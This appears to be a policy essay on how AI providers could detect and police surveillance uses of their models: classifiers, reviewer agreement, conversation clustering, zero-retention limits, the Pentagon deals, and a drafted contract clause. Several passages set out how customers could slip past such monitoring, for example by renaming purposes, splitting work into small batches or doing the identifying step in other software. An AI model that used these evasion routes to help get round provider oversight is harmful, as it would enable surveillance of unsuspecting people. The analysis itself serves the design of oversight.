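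OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform one that works from a written policy. This advantage matters less for surveillance than for spam, because few companies are likely to have seen tens of thousands of real surveillance requests.

### Whether human reviewers agree

Human review is the usual remedy for false alarms, but it depends on different reviewers reaching the same decision about the same case. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

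The correction is important when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag ten requests out of 100 and give the same verdict on 90. Chance alone would make them agree on 82, because each approves 90% of requests, so their kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. They both flagged only five of the 15 requests that at least one of them flagged.

The two people who labelled the Bluesky posts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.813. That is probably near the best a company could hope for, since they were colleagues on the same research project, and a quarter of the posts came from verified organisations and contained nothing objectionable. Bluesky's categories, such as pornography, are also mostly visible on the page, whereas a reviewer cannot see whether a customer is compiling a file to check a supplier or "to surveil" somebody, in the words of Anthropic's policy.

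When two models in the experiment disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. Human reviewers are likely to disagree in the same way. If a reporter asks to trace a minister's yacht, one reviewer could cite the ban on tracking property and another the exemption for journalism.

Reviewers would probably agree more often if the company asked them for facts before a verdict. A form could ask whether the AI's answer identifies people who did not take part in the conversation, how many it identifies, whether it reveals their politics, religion or health, and what the customer said about consent. If two reviewers record the same facts but reach different verdicts, the rule is unclear and needs rewriting. If they record different facts, one of them has misread the conversation.

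### Grouping conversations without reading them

A company can look for patterns across accounts without letting staff browse conversations. Anthropic described one system for doing this, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and description. Staff see the groups, such as "help with job applications", but not the conversations. The system drops groups that contain too few people, so that nobody can recognise an individual in them.

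In the protest example, this method might reveal a group called "sorting social media users by political views" that nobody had thought to write a classifier for. An investigator could then ask permission to view the accounts behind it. Anthropic reported that its safety staff could, under access controls, trace such a group back to accounts.

The minimum group size that protects users' privacy also limits what the method can find. The Malian platform was the work of one subscriber, and a project with a single author may never form a group that reaches the minimum. Lowering the minimum to catch him would also expose the one user with a rare disease. The method is suited to finding surveillance that many customers attempt in similar ways, and account review to finding people working alone, so a company that relied on only one would miss much of what the other finds.

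The summaries also depend on the accuracy of the model that writes them. If it describes the sorting of 25 Iranian posts as "analysing social media sentiment", the batch is grouped with marketing firms' work and nobody looks further.

### Customers whose work a company cannot see

All of this works only if the company can see the requests. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still check a request while the model is answering it, and the company could keep the verdict and discard the text. A reviewer would then see that an account had triggered the surveillance classifier 40 times last week, but could not read the requests. The reviewer could ask the customer for an explanation, but it might be false. Anthropic excluded some customers with such agreements from the Clio analysis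 it described.

In an April 2026 filing to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic said it had no visibility into Claude, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified military networks, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday also reported the filing's claim that Anthropic cannot manipulate the model there.

Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the Pentagon was calling the company a risk that might interfere with military operations. But if the claim is accurate, Anthropic could not have reviewed, investigated or closed accounts, and its ban on mass surveillance of Americans depended only on Claude's trained refusals and the Pentagon's willingness to keep its word. The refusals would also have been weak protection in this setting, since an analyst can ask Claude to match 4,000 phones to addresses without mentioning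 where the phones were.

OpenAI says its cloud-based arrangement with the Pentagon lets it run classifiers and verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. But only staff with the right clearance can see an alert from a classified network. They cannot show it to an outside expert or compare it with another company's findings, the methods investigators used to solve several of the public cases.

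A customer can also move the work out of a company's reach. The Malian platform runs on its owner's machines with local models, so Anthropic could stop helping to improve it but could not shut it down. For software projects, detection does little good unless it happens before the product is finished.

### The privacy cost of watching customers

A company that scans every conversation for signs of surveillance watches a very large number of people without suspecting any of them. By the number and suspicion tests this is mass surveillance, and a company would be inconsistent if it called it something else because the purpose is good. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Human rights workers, whom the rules are meant to protect, have particular reason to worry about who else reads what they write.

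The company can best defend its monitoring as a bank justifies screening for money laundering. Customers know the rules, the purpose is narrow, and software checks far more of the data than staff do. Unlike a government, the company cannot arrest anybody. This defence is persuasive when a classifier checks a request and the company keeps no copy. It weakens as the company stores more conversations, because others want access to them. According to *The Atlantic*, the data the Pentagon wanted to analyse during its talks with Anthropic included questions people had asked chatbots. If a government knows that a company keeps conversations for a year to detect surveillance, it can demand them for its own surveillance.

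European judges have dealt with the same problem in cable interception, and AI companies could adopt their requirements fairly easily. A company could delete unflagged conversations quickly, require a second person's approval before a reviewer opens one, record every opening, and let an outside auditor inspect the records. Under these rules, it would miss some banned surveillance. For example, an investigator who notices a suspicious account in June may find that the requests from March have been deleted, along with the evidence that 160 small batches formed one operation.

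Microsoft has investigated suspected surveillance without looking at customers' content. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud service to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), by the company's president, Brad Smith, describes the response. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but its privacy commitments stop it from opening customers' files to investigate. The reviewers therefore examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the report, including figures on storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft told the Israeli defence ministry that it was disabling certain subscriptions.

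The Microsoft case is the strongest evidence that a company can enforce a surveillance ban without reading what customers write, but Microsoft had unusual advantages. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not reach because of its privacy commitments. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that the company would not say how it would keep the military from using its other subscriptions for the same work. An Israeli security official said the decision had not damaged the army's capabilities.

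Recordings of a population's phone calls take up so much storage that they show up in a customer's bills. But a customer who uses a language model to sort 4,000 marchers by their politics sends only 160 short requests and pays a few dollars, so billing records would not distinguish that customer from an ordinary small business.

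## Six requests judged under each definition

A company's answer to a surveillance request often depends on which rules it applies. The six requests below differ in who is asking, how many people the search affects and where the data comes from. No two of the five sets of rules in the table give the same answers to all six. "Does not apply" means the rules do not regulate that customer or act, although another law may. A "special agreement" is either OpenAI's approval of a police or intelligence customer or a tailored government contract with Anthropic.

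| Request | American intelligence law | European human rights law | EU AI Act | OpenAI's and Anthropic's public policies | OpenAI's Pentagon clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private user wants an ex-partner's address and daily routine | does not apply | binds states, not the user | does not apply | both forbid it | does not apply |
| Police match live street cameras against one abducted child's face | does not apply | allows it under a clear law with safeguards | allows it if national law does and a court or independent authority approves | both forbid it without a special agreement | does not apply to police |
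| An analyst summarises the intercepted messages of 10,000 foreigners, some written to Americans | allows it if the agency collected them lawfully | allows it with end-to-end safeguards | excludes national security | both forbid it without a special agreement | probably allows it, but not for the NSA |
| An agency searches purchased location data once, for everyone who visited a place of worship | allows it, on the government's reading | probably forbids it without a specific reason | does not forbid it | both forbid it without a special agreement | disputed |
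| A developer wants code that ranks all residents' posts by hostility to the government | does not cover writing the code | would probably forbid a state to run it | forbids it only if the ranking leads to certain kinds of bad treatment | Anthropic forbids it, OpenAI probably does | disputed |
| A health department studies movement with anonymised phone data | does not apply | allows it if the data identifies nobody | does not forbid it | Anthropic allows it, OpenAI probably does | does not apply |

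### The ex-partner's address

Only the companies' own policies cover this request. Intelligence law, the European Convention and the Pentagon contract regulate governments, and the AI Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A rule against "mass" surveillance would not cover the request either, because the request concerns one person.

The request depends on "consent" under Anthropic's policy and "authorization" under OpenAI's. A reviewer cannot see whether the ex-partner agreed, but can guess that she probably didn't, because if she had, she would tell the user herself where she lives and when she leaves for work. A father who has to deliver custody papers has a proper reason to want the address, but he doesn't need to know when she goes to the gym. A model can explain how process servers deliver papers without giving him either.

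A user can hide his motive by saying that the woman he is asking about is an old school friend. The only clue may then be in the account's history, such as a question the week before about how to tell whether somebody has blocked his number.

### One abducted child and a city's cameras

European human rights law and the AI Act treat this search similarly. The Act allows police to search for abduction victims in real time, under the conditions in the table. Under the Convention, a government could show a pressing social need for this search far more easily than Russia could when its police looked for a peaceful protester on the metro.

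The companies are stricter than the law. OpenAI bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", whatever the purpose. Anthropic requires consent for tracking a person and lists facial recognition as an example. The child's parents could perhaps consent for her, but the software also measures the face of everyone who walks past, without their consent.

A police force could seek a special agreement, but it would have to do so before a child disappears. Neither company's public policy has an emergency rule like the AI Act's.

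The Pentagon clause prohibits "deliberate tracking" of U.S. persons. If the Army lent its system to the search, that wording would cover tracking the child, who is American. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, but the published clause lists no permitted cases.

Software can detect that the cameras are live and count the faces on the list it compares with the footage. A list of 30,000 faces, rather than one, would not fit the officers' account. Checking whether a court approved the search, or whether anyone abducted the child at all, requires documents outside the model.

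### The messages of 10,000 foreigners

American intelligence law and European human rights law both allow this work in principle, although it is mass surveillance by the number test. Under American law, the legality depends on who is targeted. Each of the 10,000 can be a lawful target under Section 702, and collecting messages from Americans who wrote to them counts as incidental. After the existing approvals expire in March 2027, the agency's authority to collect a message may also depend on when it did so. If a European agency did the same work on messages from a tapped cable, the human rights court would call it bulk interception and ask who approved the categories of selector and who checked the selectors linked to individuals.

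The companies' consent rules forbid the work unless a special agreement replaces them, because the people being intercepted have not consented. If OpenAI approves the customer, its principles for governments do not rule out monitoring the foreigners abroad, because they restrict only surveillance of people within the government's own jurisdiction. OpenAI protects the Americans at home only from "unauthorized or unconstrained" analysis of their messages.

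The deciding word in the Pentagon clause is "intentionally". The analyst knows that Americans wrote some of the messages, but she is not looking for them, so she complies with the clause under the narrow reading of the word.

How the clause applies to her may also depend on which office she works for. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) explains that the NSA's work generally falls under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which governs covert intelligence gathering, as does some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI reportedly told a colleague that the contract does not cover Title 50 work by the intelligence agencies. So an analyst supporting a military operation at Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, might be able to use the model on messages that an NSA analyst could not.

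The request does not show which office sent it or how the agency obtained the messages, but the contract and the agency's records should. The analyst's prompts show how she treats the Americans. If she asks what each target said about a port, the Americans are incidental, but they become the subject if she asks which of them support a strike there. That change might not come until her fortieth prompt, so a reviewer would need the account's history to notice it.

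### Everyone who visited a place of worship

The rules differ most on this search. European judges would probably object to it because it reveals people's religion and none of them was under suspicion when it began. The AI Act does not cover it, since a phone's location is not biometric data. In American law the deciding fact is that the agency bought the data, but a June 2026 ruling made that fact harder to rely on.

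In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine justices agreed that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location records. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, detectives got a warrant for the locations of all phones within 150 metres of it around that time. Google sent them data on 19 users without their names. The detectives chose nine, received those users' movements over two hours, and then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

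The government argued that such a short period reveals little about anyone's life. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that officers with such a database can choose a sensitive site and see who shows up, for example at a protest march or a political rally. She also rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by letting a company store the records. The Court did not decide whether the detectives' warrant was good enough.

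The search of the place of worship is close to what Kagan described, except that the agency buys the data instead of demanding it. Resch concludes in *Surveillance for Sale* that no court has directly decided whether such a purchase needs a warrant. Tokson found in *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) that most government bodies regard buying data as a valid way around the Constitution's limits, though some do not. The FBI still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

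Laperruque, whom Resch quotes, compares these purchases to police without a warrant paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key. The comparison is a little unfair, because a landlord has no right to sell keys, while a broker sells the same file to advertisers every day. Kagan's view that people do not really share their movements by using ordinary phone services is a better argument against the purchases. Her point that people use Google's record as a personal journal applies less well, because people don't use brokers' files that way.

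The question has become more pressing because Google moved these records onto users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google was the only company known to respond to them, so an agency that wants to know who was at a certain place has more reason to buy that information.

Searching only the pavement outside the building would not help much either. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* calls it illogical to require a warrant for tracking people inside a church but not for tracking them as they enter and leave.

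The Pentagon clause covers purchased data, but a single search may not count as "tracking", as with Carson's example of the mosque in Tulsa. Both companies' public policies avoid that problem.

The reason for the search is missing. Suppose somebody left a bomb outside a synagogue early on Saturday, and detectives want to know which phones were nearby between six and seven. They are trying to protect the congregation, but their request could be worded almost the same as one from an agency compiling a list of Jews. A warrant would distinguish the two. Without one, outsiders have little evidence for telling them apart. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make federal law enforcement agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

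### Code that ranks posts by hostility

Most of the rules concern watching people, which the developer has not yet done. Anthropic's policy covers the request most clearly, because it forbids customers to "build, improve, or enhance" the surveillance capabilities of tools meant for prohibited uses. OpenAI forbids classifying people by their social behaviour, which would cover a model that did the ranking itself but less clearly covers one that only writes the ranking program. OpenAI's ban on "attempts to compromise the privacy of others" probably covers the second case.

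The AI Act's ban on social scoring has the same gap here as it does for the "presumed loyalty" score. Under the Convention, a state that ran the program would have to show a pressing social need for a list of its critics. If an officer had OpenAI's model write the code and then ran it with another company's model, he could argue that he had not used OpenAI's system "for domestic surveillance". The better answer is that building a surveillance tool counts as using the system for surveillance, but the clause does not mention tools.

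Code can help show what it is for. A political scientist studying public anger needs the text and date of each post to calculate a monthly average, while a security ministry needs to know who wrote each post, so its program must store an author with every score. A classifier can look for that author column. The column is not proof of surveillance, because a careful researcher may keep authors to avoid overcounting one prolific person, but it gives a reviewer reason to ask why the program stores them.

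A developer can also rename "hostility" as "churn risk" and "residents" as "customers". The account's history may still reveal the real purpose, for example if the test data consists of remarks about the president, but only a contract or an investigation can establish who the client is.

### Phone data without names

None of the rules forbids the health department's study as described, but that depends on the data being truly anonymised. The data in *Chatrie* also had no names at first. Google's records located a phone as often as every two minutes, and the second batch the police received showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. With similar data, the department could match phones to their owners, as an analyst could with the marchers' phones.

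The department might mean either of two kinds of file. One has a row for every phone, with a code in place of the owner's name. The other has a row for each district and hour, recording for instance that 412 phones moved from the harbour to the old town. The district file is enough to estimate how fast an infection will spread. Nobody can use it to follow a patient, provided the department removes very small counts, which can identify someone.

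Anthropic exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis", which, read literally, includes the file with a row for every phone. Software can distinguish the two files by their columns. A reviewer with the account's history can see whether the department later uploads property records, which would let it match phones to homes. A contract has to specify whether the department may pass the data to the immigration authorities.

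### Which check can settle which question

The facts that decide these cases fall into three groups, according to who is able to establish them.

| Who checks | Parts of a definition | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that reads one request and its answer | live face matching; the number of faces in the comparison list; whether the answer identifies, locates or ranks people; whether it reveals religion, politics or health; whether code stores a score beside an author | the customer renames things, or does the revealing step in other software |
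| A reviewer with the account's history | the number of people across all requests; repeated searches for one person; a shift from foreigners to Americans; later attempts to put names to anonymous data | the company has deleted the history, or cannot see the customer's network |
| Somebody with evidence from outside | legal authority; consent; purpose; how the customer got the data; where the people live and what citizenship they hold | the documents are vague or false |

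A reviewer has to judge whether surveillance is "mass", because counting the people involved means looking at many requests. OpenAI's ban on live identification is one of the easiest rules to enforce because a classifier can judge "real-time". Almost all the words in the Pentagon clause, including "intentionally", "domestic", "U.S. persons" and "consistent with applicable laws", need outside evidence. OpenAI relies on its classifiers to protect its red lines, but no classifier can apply this clause as written. OpenAI would first have to turn it into a test of the text itself, such as "the answer matches phones to home addresses", and that test would also block some lawful work.

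Most alarms are false when violations are rare, so a company should let software block a request automatically only if few honest customers would make it. Under that rule, software could block live face matching on a general commercial service, but not requests for somebody's address, which people look up all the time for ordinary reasons.

### A model clause

The following clause for a government customer is an original illustration that no company or government has adopted. It does not use the words "mass", "domestic" or "surveillance".

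1. *Covered uses.* The customer may use the model to identify, locate, follow, profile or rank people, or to write software that does so, only under a search record. A single search needs a record, whoever collected the data and whether or not the customer paid for it.
2. *Search record.* An official who will not run the search signs the record beforehand. It states the legal basis, the reason, the people or incident concerned, and the date on which the customer will delete the results. If the customer would need a warrant to demand the data from the company that first collected it, the record must include a warrant.
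3. *Automatic checks.* Software blocks live face matching, and answers that reveal the religion, politics or health of identifiable people, unless a record covers them.
4. *Account review.* Once an account's requests have concerned 500 people in a month, a reviewer examines them as one operation and compares them with the records.
5. *Other people.* Answers do not identify anyone whom the record does not cover, whatever that person's nationality. A second official may approve exceptions.
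6. *Statistics.* The clause does not restrict results about groups of ten or more people, unless the customer tries to identify someone in them.

The classifier's work is in the third paragraph and the reviewer's in the fourth. The record supplies what neither can find in the text.

### The clause and the intercepted messages

NSA analysts already write down a reason for each Section 702 target, so the agency can use its existing list as the required record for the 10,000 foreigners.

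The review threshold fails because the analyst passes 500 people on her first morning, as would any intelligence customer of any size. A reviewer who has to examine every account constantly will soon examine none of them properly. A better trigger is the difference between the number of people in the record and the number the answers concern. If the record lists 10,000 people and the month's answers concern 16,000, the reviewer should ask who the other 6,000 are.

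The fifth paragraph protects the Americans without requiring anyone to find out who is American, which an email address does not show. But if a target arranges to buy machine parts from a man in Ohio, the analyst's summary will mention only "a contact" until a second official releases the name. If 1% of the 10,000 summaries led to a request for a name, and each request took 15 minutes, the official would spend 25 hours on them. The agency could fairly ask for an emergency rule like the one in the AI Act.

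Bad records are a more serious weakness. An inspector who spent two minutes on each of 10,000 reasons would need 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. OpenAI says of oversight in general that it is nearly impossible for small teams using "paper-era methods" to review systems that work at machine speed. The inspector could instead read a random sample of 300 reasons. If one reason in twenty were worthless, the sample would include about 15 of them, enough to show that the agency had a problem.

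The clause does not work for bulk collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, where the agency has no list of targets. It would forbid the model to summarise calls collected in bulk, and the Pentagon would probably refuse to sign. Negotiators could let the record name categories of selector that an independent body has approved, as the European judges do, but the people in the recordings would then lose the protection of an individual reason. Better drafting cannot avoid the choice between forbidding the summaries and giving up that protection.

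### The clause and the place of worship

The first paragraph covers this search because it applies to a single search of purchased data. The agency therefore needs a record, and a lazy official might sign one giving "possible extremism at the site" as the reason. The warrant requirement exists so that a judge reviews such reasons.

The agency's lawyers would dispute that requirement. They could argue that *Chatrie* concerned detectives and Google, and that the Supreme Court has not decided whether an intelligence agency needs a warrant for the same records. The clause makes the answer depend on that unsettled law. The parties could avoid the argument by writing that a search of location data about people in the United States always requires a warrant. But the government would then be giving up a power it claims to have by law, and a company with little bargaining strength might not get it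 to agree.

The automatic check can miss the request because the analyst need not mention religion. She can enter only coordinates and a radius. Software could compare these with a map of places of worship, but it would also flag the detectives looking for a bank robber, because their circle around the Virginia credit union included a church. They could respond to the flag by showing their warrant.

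The analyst might also run the location search in ordinary database software, which the AI company never sees, and give the model only a list of 400 phones to match with home addresses. Nothing in the list shows that the owners pray in the same building. The clause still requires a record, because matching phones to addresses identifies people. If she attaches a record from an unrelated fraud case, the request will look complete to the classifier and the reviewer. Only an inspector with access to the agency's database logs would find out where the phones came from.
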